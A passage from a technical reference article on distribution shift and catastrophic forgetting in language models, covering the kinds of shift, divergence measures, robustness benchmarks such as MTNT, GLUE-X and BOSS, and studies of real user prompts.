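# Distribution shift and catastrophic forgetting in language models: measurement, worst-case training and adaptation

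## What distribution shift and catastrophic forgetting are

A language model learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to predict or produce more text. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it receives in use. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge when a model trains on new data. The first problem often leads to the second. When a model does badly on an unfamiliar kind of text, developers may train it further on that text and then find that it has become worse at something it used to do well.

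Machine translation provides a well-measured example of distribution shift. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, trained an English–French system on about 2.2 million sentence pairs from European Parliament proceedings and news commentary, then tested it on news articles and Reddit comments. It scored 33.52 on the news and 21.77 on Reddit in BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how much the output's word sequences overlap with a human translation. In the French–English direction, a commenter's remark about missing the chance to sulk in the underground was translated as "I do not know what is going on in the metro". BLEU scores on different test sets are not strictly comparable, because some texts are harder to translate than others. But further training on some 36,000 Reddit examples raised the English–French score on Reddit to 29.73, closing about two thirds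 of the gap, so most of the gap probably came from the shift rather than from Reddit comments being harder to translate.

The gap has narrowed since. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, scored newer systems on the same Reddit data with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. A conventional English–French model trailed GPT-3.5 by about one point on clean text and by almost four on the Reddit comments. None of the open models in the comparison used any technique designed for robustness. It is unclear why the larger ones cope better, since two multilingual systems with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters reacted very differently to scrambled letters. Large language models probably cope better partly because their web-scale training text already contains a lot of informal writing, which makes Reddit less of a shift for them.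 Social media text is now routine test material, and the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from the field's annual competition, lists it among four standard domains.

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model, by training it further on a narrow dataset of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions about those authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but it lost 19.6 points on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge and reasoning, and 9.4 points on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. Nothing in the invented biographies contradicts those tests. After the same training, another model, Llama-3-8B, lost only 3.6 points on MMLU but 21.7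 on IFEval, so the new data alone does not determine which ability suffers.

### The assumption behind ordinary training

Michel defines a task as a set of possible inputs x, a set of possible outputs y, and a joint distribution p(x, y) that gives the probability of each pair. In English-to-French translation, x is an English sentence, y is a French sentence, and p(x, y) is high for pairs that occur in practice and are good translations of each other. The joint distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) is the probability of each input and p(y | x) is the probability of each output given that input.

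Training needs a loss ℓ(θ; x, y), a number that grows as a model with parameters θ does worse on one example. What a developer would like to minimise is the expected loss over the whole distribution:

R_p(θ) = E over (x, y) from p of ℓ(θ; x, y)

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has the full distribution. The developer has n examples and minimises their average instead:

(1/n) × [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

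This is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Its justification is that the average loss approaches the expected loss as n grows, provided that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution the model will face (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*).

Now suppose the inputs and outputs in use follow another distribution, q. Users then need a low R_q(θ), but training still minimises an estimate of R_p(θ). The assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution fails, even if the examples are independent and plentiful and the optimiser works perfectly. More data from p does not fix this, because it only improves the estimate of R_p(θ). Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2026), in *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, observe that the assumption often fails in everyday text classification because people keep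 finding new topics to discuss.

The condition that q differs from p is too loose to support any theory, though. Michel gives the extreme example of a yes/no task in which q reverses every correct answer. A perfect model of p would then always be wrong on q, and no training on p could have prepared it. Useful work on shift therefore starts by restricting how q may differ from p.

### Four forms of shift

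Under *covariate shift*, the input distribution changes from p(x) to q(x), but the distribution of right answers for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a classifier that learned to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews of kitchen appliances may have to judge reviews of headphones. The vocabulary is new, but a given sentence still expresses the same opinion. In principle, we can correct for the shift by weighting each training example by q(x)/p(x), so that inputs common in use count for more. Weighting cannot help with inputs that never occur in the training data, which is nearly all inputs when they are whole sentences.

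*Label shift* changes how common each output is, from p(y) to q(y), while p(x | y), the distribution of text within each class, stays fixed. Suppose a certain phrase is five times as common in abusive comments as in harmless ones. If 2% of all comments are abusive, a comment with the phrase has about a 9% chance of being abusive. If a public quarrel raises the share to 20%, that chance rises to 56%, even though the wording of abusive and harmless comments hasn't changed. A filter that still assumes the 2% rate will let through far too many abusive comments.

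In *concept shift*, the input distribution stays the same but the correct output for a given input changes, so p(y | x) becomes q(y | x). The survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. (The survey calls this "label shift", so readers need to check which definition a paper uses.) Michel's example is the word "queer", which some speakers use as an insult and others as a reclaimed term. In both cases, the input lacks context. Adding the product category to the review removes the contradiction, leaving a covariate shift or no shift at all. Users of current chat models often supply the missing information by stating the context or task in the prompt along with the text.

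*Subpopulation shift* is a change in the proportions of the groups, such as dialects or topics, that make up the data. The training distribution is α₁p₁ + … + α_K p_K, where p_k is the distribution of group k and α_k is its share. In use, the groups are the same but their shares become β₁, …, β_K. Suppose a classifier's training text is 95% American English and 5% Scottish English, and it gets 92% of the American texts and 70% of the Scottish ones right. Its average accuracy is 90.9%. On a service where half the texts are in Scottish English, the average falls to 81%, even though the model and the dialects haven't changed. *Worst-group accuracy*, here 70%, does not depend on the shares, and the average cannot fall below it for any mix of the groups.

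Real shifts usually combine more than one type. Moving a translation system from news to Reddit comments mostly changes the inputs, but "sub" on Reddit usually means a discussion community and needs a different translation there, which is concept shift. The types are even harder to separate in language modelling, because each stretch of text is first an output and then part of the input for what follows.

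### Causes, and changes of wording against changes of source

Researchers also sort shifts by their cause. The most obvious cause is time, as topics come and go and words change meaning. Language also varies by place, and Michel cites a translation system that turned "good morning" into "attack them" because of dialect differences. Even within one place and year, users differ in age, background and purpose. The way people collect data can also introduce patterns that don't exist elsewhere. In natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, crowd workers asked to write contradicting sentences often just added "not" or "never". Models then learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction, and failed on pairs where a negated sentence does follow.

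This classification supports fewer theorems than the mathematical one, but it is often more useful for choosing a remedy. For example, collecting newer text helps when the shift is due to the passage of time, but it does not correct annotators' habit of using negation if the new annotators follow the same instructions.

Michel also distinguishes local from global shift. A *local* shift alters individual texts in a way that a simple transformation could reproduce, such as swapping letters. A *global* shift is a change of source that no such transformation captures. Reddit comments contain both. Michel counted 2.18 spelling errors per 100 words in the English comments, which is few but still ten times the 0.21 in a standard news test set. Peters and Martins tested two spelling correctors, each run before translation. When at least half of the words contained artificial errors, the stronger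 corrector raised the conventional model's score by more than 40 COMET points. On the Reddit comments, both correctors lowered every system's score by at least a point. The correctors had been trained on other kinds of text, so they were also affected by distribution shift, and misspelling was never the main difficulty. Michel's system also produced too few contractions and too little of the informal French "tu", which a system does not learn to use from parliamentary speeches.

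### The stages of a model's lifetime

A chat model is trained on several distributions in sequence, whereas the discussion so far has assumed one for training and one for testing. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides this training into three stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in websites, books and academic papers. The pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably follow requests, because requests with helpful answers are a small part of what people publish.

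*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers. This is the first deliberate shift, from documents in general to a much narrower set of prompts and answers chosen by the developer. In the third stage, alignment, many developers use *reinforcement learning*. The model produces its own answers, each answer receives a reward score, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training data therefore changes throughout this stage, because every update changes the answers the model produces next. If the score comes from a second model trained on human comparisons of earlier answers, that model also faces a shift, because the answers it rates become increasingly unlike those it was trained on.

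After deployment, a model receives prompts from real users that differ from the developer's, and the world changes while the model doesn't, so developers update it. *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two directions of updating. A hospital that adapts a general model to medicine moves it "vertically", from general to specific, and risks losing some of its general abilities. Updating can also be "horizontal", through time, as when a social media company retrains its model on each season's posts and risks losing what the model learned in earlier rounds. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes an update made with this risk in mind. Its developers trained an existing model, Nemotron 3 Super, on new material mixed with chat and reasoning answers from the unmodified model and part of that model's original post-training data. Repeating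 old material during new training is called *replay*.

Outsiders can seldom measure these shifts directly because much of the training data of released models is not public. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* classifies many studies as "assumed shift" because the researchers assumed, without checking, that the training and test data differed.

### Forgetting as shift in reverse

After an update, the most recent training data follows a distribution p_new. People who go on using the model as before still send it inputs from p_old. The model is thus being used on data that its latest training did not represent, which is the same failure of ERM's assumption with the roles exchanged: the old uses are now out-of-distribution. Prashant and colleagues define forgetting in just these terms, as the rise in average loss on the old distribution:

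forgetting = L_old(after the update) − L_old(before the update)

Minimising loss on the new data does nothing to hold this difference down, because L_old does not appear in the objective.

There is one difference from ordinary shift, and the remedies depend on it. The updated model started from parameters that already suited the old data. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, point out that a learner with a convex objective, one with a single lowest point, always finishes in the same place whatever it learned before. It forgets the old task completely, apart from chance similarities between the tasks. A neural network's end point depends on where it began, so some of the old ability can survive if the update is small or avoids the directions that matter to the old task. (The Fisher matrix, which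 comes later, is a way to estimate those directions.)

The effect got its name from experiments on very small networks. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) describes the best known, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published in 1989. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five rounds, accuracy on the ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by round 15 the network could not answer any of the old sums. Roger Ratcliff reported similar results for other networks in 1990. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

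The explanation given then still holds. A network stores everything it learns in one shared set of weights. This lets it generalise from one example to another, but it also means that changing the weights for a new example disturbs what it learned from earlier ones. French treats this as part of the *stability–plasticity* problem, in which a learner has to be sensitive to new input without being radically disrupted by it.

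Two early findings are relevant to current models. The first was that some networks that seemed to have lost everything relearned the old material very quickly, so the knowledge was more inaccessible than lost, although later work showed that this is not true of all forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a similar result from Kotha and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning skews a language model's inference of which task it has been given but does not erase the ability itself. The second finding was that interference disappeared when a network was first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain. Large-scale pretraining on language resembles this, which may be why Qwen3-4B lost a fifth of the MMLU scale and not everything, but pretraining evidently does not eliminate the problem.

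### Measuring the distance between distributions

A common measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(p‖q) = sum over all outcomes x of p(x) × log(p(x)/q(x))

It averages, over data from p, the logarithm of how much likelier each outcome is under p than under q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose that a training corpus is 90% formal sentences and 10% informal, while users write half of each. With natural logarithms:

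KL(training‖use) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

KL(use‖training) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

The order of the two distributions matters. KL(use‖training) is larger because users often write informal sentences, which are rare in the corpus. If the corpus had none, KL(use‖training) would be infinite, while KL(training‖use) would rise only to 0.69.

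Ordinary training also involves KL divergence. Most language models are trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the right output. The expected value of this loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model's. Minimising it therefore moves the model's distribution towards that of its training data, whatever that data is.

KL is a weak predictor of how much a model's performance will drop. Michel notes that guarantees based on it are usually too loose to be meaningful. A more practical measure is the *proxy A-distance*, 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell texts from the two sources apart. It is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never errs. In comparisons that Michel cites, the proxy A-distance was competitive at predicting how far accuracy drops on a new domain.

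### Preparing beforehand and adapting afterwards

Developers can train a model to be robust before a shift occurs, or adapt it afterwards with data from the new distribution. One method of robust training is *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), which minimises the highest expected loss over a chosen set of distributions, called the uncertainty set, instead of the expected loss on a single distribution.

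Robust training cannot replace adaptation, because it protects only against distributions chosen in advance. Reweighting old text cannot supply facts about people invented last week or the grammar of a language absent from the corpus. Expanding the set of distributions to cover everything also fails, because the set then includes cases as hopeless as the reversed yes/no task, and a model trained to guard against those does not do well on any distribution.

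Adaptation, by contrast, needs examples of the new distribution, and these tend to arrive after the model has already failed. It also assumes a single new distribution, whereas a deployed model serves many groups at once, including the Scottish users in the earlier example, who are there from the first day. Each round of adaptation also risks further forgetting.

Translation results give some support to the idea that broad training can now replace both. Typing errors that ruined the output of older systems hardly affect the newest ones, even without any special method. But even on Reddit comments, fine-tuning still improved a broadly trained model. NLLB, a translation model that covers 202 languages, scored 79.20 on the English–French comments as released and 80.85 after Peters and Martins fine-tuned it on text of the same kind.

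## Benchmarks built to test language models on shifted text

A benchmark for distribution shift needs two sources of text for the same task. Researchers train a model on one source, test it on held-out examples from that source (*in-distribution*) and from the other (*out-of-distribution*), and report the gap in performance. The task and the possible answers must stay the same, or the gap will reflect more than the change of text.

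In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained T5-large, a pretrained model with about 740 million parameters, to label Amazon product reviews as positive, negative or neutral, then tested it on six other collections of text. They also measured how similar each collection was to the Amazon reviews, using a model to represent the meaning of each text as a vector and comparing the collections' average vectors.

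| Test set | Text | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | product reviews | 100 | 90.94 |
| DSC | product reviews | 86.02 | 95.63 |
| DynaSent | sentences that models find hard | 57.30 | 47.38 |
| Yelp | customer reviews | 49.22 | 89.25 |
| IMDb | film reviews | 36.67 | 92.69 |
| SST | sentences from film reviews | 33.70 | 75.16 |
| SemEval | tweets | 24.74 | 49.90 |

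The same model's accuracy falls by 44 points on one test set and rises by 5 on another. Similarity to the Amazon reviews explains little of this difference. DynaSent is closer to them than Yelp is, but accuracy on it is 42 points lower, probably because its makers looked for sentences that models get wrong. DSC and IMDb contain no neutral reviews, which are the hardest class. IMDb and SST both cover films, but IMDb reviews average about 230 words and SST items average 19, so the model has much less text to use on SST.

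Different labelling rules can also produce a performance gap. Yuan and colleagues tested named-entity recognition on legal documents whose labels put every legal entity under "miscellaneous". A model that learned other categories from Wikipedia can score poorly there because it follows a different labelling convention, even if it handles legal prose well. One check is to train a second model on the shifted source. If that model also does badly, the items are hard or the labels are inconsistent. Another check is to have people answer the same items. Neither check helps if the model saw the test data during pretraining, a problem that has grown with the size of training corpora.

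### MTNT and the translation robustness tasks

The Reddit comments in the translation example at the start of this reference come from MTNT (Machine Translation of Noisy Text), which Michel and Graham Neubig released in 2018. They collected comments in English, French and Japanese and discarded those that contained links, came from bots or were clearly in another language. English and French comments had to include at least one word absent from a large corpus of standard translation training text. In all three languages, a comment also needed at least one line whose probability per token, under a simple language model trained on such text, was lower than that of 99% of the corpus. After removing extremes such as pictures made of punctuation, they sampled 15,000 comments per language, commissioned professional translations and checked the test portion by hand.

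Michel and Neubig used this procedure to measure the shift, whereas many later benchmarks assume it exists. The procedure also makes MTNT unrepresentative of Reddit, because it excludes the many comments that look like ordinary prose.

MTNT covers four translation directions. The table gives BLEU scores for Michel's baseline before and after fine-tuning on Reddit data, and for the 2019 competition, which used new comments.

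| Direction | MTNT test pairs | Baseline | After fine-tuning | 2019 baseline | Best 2019 entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–French | 1,020 | 21.77 | 29.73 | 22.1 | 41.39 |
| French–English | 1,022 | 23.27 | 30.29 | 25.6 | 47.93 |
| English–Japanese | 1,002 | 9.02 | 12.45 | 8.4 | 17.73 |
| Japanese–English | 1,020 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 5.8 | 16.41 |

The competition was a shared task at WMT, the annual machine translation conference. In *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2019) report 23 submissions from 11 teams. Naver Labs Europe had the best BLEU score in every translation direction, and professional translators also rated its output highest in all but English–Japanese.

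Much of the 22-point gain came from better translation in general rather than greater robustness. Charles University's system was already more than 10 BLEU points above the baseline before training on any Reddit data, and fine-tuning on MTNT added only about 2 more. Naver's team gained over 5 points by cleaning its training corpus. Entrants could also train on MTNT, so the task measured adaptation at least as much as robustness. *CUNI System for the WMT19 Robustness Task* (2019), the Charles University paper, reports that fine-tuning lowered quality on news, especially from French to English.

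The 2020 task tested how well systems translated unfamiliar text before and after adapting to it. Michel describes a "zero-shot" phase, in which teams translated toxic Wikipedia comments, speech transcripts and new Reddit comments using only systems trained on other data, followed by a "few-shot" phase, in which they had one week to fine-tune on a small amount of each kind of text. The languages were English–German and English–Japanese, and 11 teams made 59 submissions. Human judges also flagged "catastrophic" errors, most commonly mistranslated names, followed by reversed sentiment and added toxicity. An average BLEU score can easily miss all of these errors, since one wrong word may be enough to reverse a sentence's meaning.

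### When an altered input is a fair test

An easier way to create shifted text is to alter existing examples, but the alteration may change the right answer. If someone replaces "friendly" with "hostile" in a sentence, its translation should change too. Michel therefore counts a perturbation as successful only if it damages the output more than it changes the meaning of the input. This criterion first appeared in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019).

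Let x be the original sentence and x′ the altered one. Let y be a human translation of x, and let m and m′ be the model's translations of x and x′. With a similarity score s between 0 and 1, the relative damage to the output is

d = [s(y, m) − s(y, m′)] / s(y, m)

or 0 if the translation has not got worse. The success score is

S = s(x, x′) + d

and the perturbation succeeds if S > 1. This is the same as requiring d > 1 − s(x, x′), where the right-hand side is the change to the input.

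One of Michel's examples is the French sentence "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès", which says that people put money straight back into more lawsuits. Misspelling three words gives "Ilss le réinvestissent dierctement en engagaent plus de procès", which a French reader can still follow. The model's translation changes from "They direct it directly by engaging more cases" to "de plus". Michel measures similarity with chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. The similarity between the two inputs is 0.81, and the translation loses 0.84 of its score. S is the sum of these, 1.65, so the perturbation counts as successful.

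A failed case shows a weakness in the metric. Misspelling two words of "C'était en Juillet 1969" changes the output from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The new output loses the month, but its chrF score does not fall because "This is" happens to match the human translation, and S is only 0.54. Across Michel's samples, chrF had a correlation of 0.59 with human similarity ratings in French and 0.50 in English. Both correlations were higher than BLEU's, but chrF is still a rough guide to meaning.

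The criterion changes which perturbations look effective. In tests on a French–English model, replacing any three words with the most harmful substitutes did the most damage, 0.256, but changed the input so much that S averaged just under 1. Swapping letters inside three words did slightly less damage, 0.236, but S averaged 1.10.

Newer test suites need the same check. *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety tests for language models, includes 9,592 sentiment examples built by restyling ordinary sentences, for instance by changing "do" to "doth" or paraphrasing the whole sentence. A paraphrase that weakens the praise in a positive sentence could make the original label wrong.

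### WILDS, GLUE-X and BOSS

Three benchmarks from 2020 to 2023 were meant to standardise these tests. *WILDS* (2020) drew on real applications, most of which did not involve language. One of its text tasks is to predict the star rating of an Amazon review, and *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (2022) notes that none of the test reviewers appear in the training set. The data covers 7,676 reviewers, according to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), and the reported score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so that high accuracy for most reviewers cannot hide low accuracy for some. Another task, CivilComments, is to classify online comments as toxic or not. It has 269,038 training and 133,782 test comments, and its score is the worst-group accuracy over eight demographic groups.

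WILDS includes only shifts that caused a large drop in performance, and leaves out datasets from several fields where performance held up. This selection makes sense for testing remedies, but it means that WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often a change of source lowers performance.

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended GLUE, a popular set of language-understanding tasks on which more than 20 models had already beaten the human baseline. It kept GLUE's training data for eight tasks and added 15 test sets from other sources. Across 21 pretrained models, scores fell by an average of 20% in relative terms on the new test sets. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.18 to 74.62.

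GLUE-X is more informative than most benchmarks because people also answered 1,000 items from each shifted set, after brief instructions and a few examples from the original data. They scored 81.3. This suggests that some items were hard or had debatable labels, so ELECTRA's 14.6-point drop overstates its problem with shift. The 6.7-point gap between ELECTRA and the human score is a better estimate of the model's shortfall.

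Yuan and colleagues built BOSS, a benchmark that covers five tasks, each with one training set and three shifted test sets. They chose large, varied training sets, then looked for test sets that came from different sources, had dissimilar content and caused a severe drop in a fine-tuned model's performance. For sentiment, they selected DynaSent, SemEval and SST as the test sets. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes BOSS as a notable attempt at a harder test.

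Yuan and colleagues used BOSS to compare fine-tuned models with larger ones that received only instructions and a few examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned models did better on four of the five in-distribution tests. On natural language inference, for example, one scored 89.40 against 71.21 for OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The exception was toxicity detection, where Meta's LLaMA-7B, with examples in the prompt, scored 89.70 and the best fine-tuned model scored 88.63. Yuan and colleagues recommend prompted models for out-of-distribution text, although their results there were mixed. With examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 beat the smaller fine-tuned models on 9 of the 15 shifted sets, and gpt-3.5-turbo beat them on 7. Both lost to the fine-tuned models on every name-recognition set.

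The comparison also favours the prompted models, because Yuan and colleagues selected shifted sets on which a fine-tuned model had done badly. Some of the larger differences, such as 74.88 against 47.38 on DynaSent, are still hard to attribute to selection alone. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest.

Test sets also become too easy as models improve. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) tested 19 fine-tuned models on common shifted test sets and found 14 cases where the models now performed well, along with many where they still failed. An average over old and new sets can therefore rise or fall just because a researcher chose different sets.

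### Effective robustness

A model may do better on shifted text simply because it is better at the task. *Effective robustness*, a measure that comes from image classification, tries to remove this effect. Researchers plot a set of baseline models by their in-distribution and shifted accuracy and fit a curve β that predicts one from the other. Then

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

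Scores from GLUE-X give a rough example of effective robustness. RoBERTa-large scored 87.83 on GLUE and 71.62 on the shifted sets, and BART-large scored 87.05 and 70.38. A line through those two points predicts 71.4 for a model that scores 87.70 on GLUE. T5-large had that GLUE score and reached 72.81 on the shifted sets, so its effective robustness is about 1.4 points. ELECTRA-large beat RoBERTa-large by 3.0 points on the shifted sets, but the line predicts a 2.1-point gain from its higher GLUE score alone. Two models are too few for a reliable fit, and a different pair would give different numbers.

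The prompted models in BOSS differ much more from the trend. In sentiment analysis, fine-tuned models that do better in-distribution also do better on shifted text. The prompted text-davinci-003 scored 84.60 on Amazon reviews, against 90.94 for the fine-tuned model, so the trend predicts a DynaSent score below about 47. It scored 74.88, which gives an effective robustness of at least 27 points.

The measure depends on a stable relation between the two accuracies, and results on BOSS do not always show one. In question answering, scores on shifted text rose slowly until the model was quite good in-distribution, then rose quickly. On one toxicity test, built from perturbed comments, these scores fell as in-distribution accuracy improved. Yuan and colleagues also report a V-shaped relation in natural language inference, but the example they plot lies between about 28% and 38% accuracy. Guessing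 among three labels would give 33%, so the V may be weak evidence of how models generalise.

Prompted models pose a further problem. Because text-davinci-003 was not fine-tuned on the Amazon training set, its Amazon score is not "in-distribution" in the way the fine-tuned model's is. It lacks the boost from learning patterns specific to that dataset, and this alone would make its gap smaller.

### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 show

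Renumbered arithmetic problems directly test whether current models depend on familiar examples. Suppose a baker sells 40 loaves on Monday and half as many on Tuesday, for a total of 60. Changing 40 to 36 changes the total to 54 but not the method. Barker, Lakha and colleagues automated such changes in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026). Their program extracts the calculation behind a problem, picks new numbers of modest size, rewrites the text and recomputes the answer. It then discards versions that fail a series of checks.

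One evaluation covered DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B). Accuracy fell by 12 to 26 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that take two to eight steps, but mostly stayed near or above 98% on two sets of shorter, more regular problems.

Some of the GSM8K drop may not be due to the new numbers. The altered problems came only from originals that a model had already solved, and a model that solves a problem nine times in ten will sometimes fail it on a second try, even unchanged. Rerunning the originals would show how large this effect is. Faulty rewrites may also be more common in longer problems. Still, a 26-point drop is large for such a small change, and these two effects are unlikely to explain all of it.

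Evidence on rewording supports the same conclusion, but much of it is older. Barker and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4-turbo lost over 25% when researchers changed questions without changing the knowledge they required. In another study they cite, reordering the answer choices on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, moved models by up to eight places in the ranking. New tests are needed to establish whether either result holds for the strongest models of late 2026.

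Detectors of AI-written text have a more severe problem, and here the training data is known. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on several detection benchmarks. A detector trained on academic peer reviews caught 99.9% of machine-written reviews at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human ones. On MAGE, a benchmark with ten kinds of text and 27 text generators, it caught 3.4% of machine-written text at the same false-alarm rate.

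In a milder test, Shen and colleagues changed only the topic, training detectors on nine of MAGE's ten domains and testing on the tenth, with each domain held out in turn. At a 1% false-alarm rate, these detectors caught an average of 58.8% of machine-written texts, compared with 80.1% for a detector trained on all ten domains. They also assigned at least a 95% probability of being machine-written to 60.4% of 5,000 human-written texts from unseen domains. These failures were largely hidden by a common summary score, the chance that a random machine-written text ranks above a random human-written one, which averaged 0.934. Pooling several benchmarks for training helped but did not close the gap. Adapting the detector with ten labelled examples of each class from the new domain, then combining it with the original, raised the detection rate to 69.0%.

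Shift does not always lower performance, though. The MAGE detector caught 89.6% of machine text in HC3, a collection of early ChatGPT answers that the detector had not trained on. This was better than its result on MAGE itself, probably because early ChatGPT answers are easier to spot.

### Whether anything is out-of-distribution for a web-trained model

It is unclear what "out-of-distribution" means for a large language model pretrained on much of the public web, because outsiders usually can't list its training examples as a detector's makers can. Tamang and colleagues count any difference from the training distribution. By that definition nearly every benchmark qualifies. A set of film reviews, for example, never has the same mixture of text as the web, even though film reviews are hardly new to the model. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language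 Models* (2024) assumes that its two test sets are out-of-distribution for the models it examines.

*Contamination*, the presence of test items in the training data, makes this worse. MTNT and its translations have been public since 2018, so GPT-3.5's small loss of quality on those comments, described earlier, could partly reflect exposure to the test set. There is no direct evidence of this. Contamination can also exaggerate a gap. If a model has memorised GSM8K's original answers, renumbering the problems removes that advantage, and the drop measures memorisation more than difficulty with new numbers.

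Yuan and colleagues raise this objection to their own results. They argue that the only confirmed shift for large models is one of time, so tests should use data released after a model's training cut-off. The model cannot have seen such data unless it copies older text, but the kind of text can still be familiar, because a film review from this month is much like one from last year. Newly generated variants have the same limitation. The next section covers studies of language change, which address how much time itself matters.

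Another reply is to define the shift relative to the last stage of training. RoBERTa had surely seen text like MAGE's held-out domains during pretraining, but never with labels for human and machine authorship. Detectors fine-tuned from it still failed on those domains, so pretraining on a kind of text does not guarantee that what a model learns in fine-tuning will carry over to that text. This definition works well for fine-tuned classifiers but is less useful for chat models, whose developers may have trained them on thousands of tasks and published few details.

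In practice, it may not matter much whether a test is labeled out-of-distribution. Contamination usually raises scores, so a low score on a public test is still evidence of a weakness, even though a high score is ambiguous. In BOSS, text-davinci-003 scored 55% on inference questions about contracts. A law firm would have had good reason not to rely on it for that task, whether or not the contracts were in its pretraining data.

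## Studies of real user prompts and of language changing over time

Researchers can also study shift as it happens by comparing what people ask a chatbot at different times and in different places. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, did this with a method called LENS. They fine-tuned models on one set of real prompts and tested them on another. On average, these models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons with models trained on data from the test setting. The paper reports this as a "73% average loss", which does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%.

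### How LENS works

The prompts come from WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, describe how they offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two public web pages to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first prompt and first answer from 479,000 English conversations and split them in three ways:

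- **Time.** They sorted the prompts by date and cut them into 12 equal parts, which they call months. A model trains on prompts up to one month and answers prompts from a later one (64 settings).
- **User group.** They treated each IP address as a user and formed eight groups, based on how early a user first appeared and how many prompts the user sent per day. A model trains on one group and answers another (56 settings).
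- **Location.** They chose nine places, including California, Moscow and Tokyo. A model trains on one and answers another (72 settings).

These 192 settings use 27 different training sets of 5,000 to 10,000 examples. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B) on each set, producing 81 models. Each model learned to imitate answers from OpenAI's models. The paper's figure of 4.68 million training prompts counts each training set once for every combination of setting and base model that uses it.

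In every setting, the evaluated model is compared with an *oracle*, a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on data from the target setting. Both models answer the same 100 target prompts, and GPT-4o picks the better answer or declares a tie. In one case, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on data from months 0–3 answered prompts from month 7. It lost 53% of its comparisons with an oracle trained on data from months 0–7, won 30% and tied 15%.

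### Measuring the shift

LENS measures shift mainly with MAUVE, a score that *MAUVE* (2021) introduced for comparing machine-written text with human text. A language model turns every text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups the vectors from both collections together. Each collection then becomes a list of shares, P or Q, giving the fraction of its texts in each cluster. MAUVE compares both lists with mixtures of the two:

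R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for λ between 0 and 1

Each λ gives a pair of divergences, KL(P‖R_λ) and KL(Q‖R_λ). These pairs are rescaled so that zero divergence becomes 1, and together they trace a curve. The score is the area under this curve. It is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for lists with almost no overlap.

The mixture keeps the divergences finite. In the earlier example of a corpus with no informal sentences, KL(use‖training) was infinite. An equal mixture of that corpus and the users' half-informal text is 75% formal and 25% informal, and

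KL(use‖mixture) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.14

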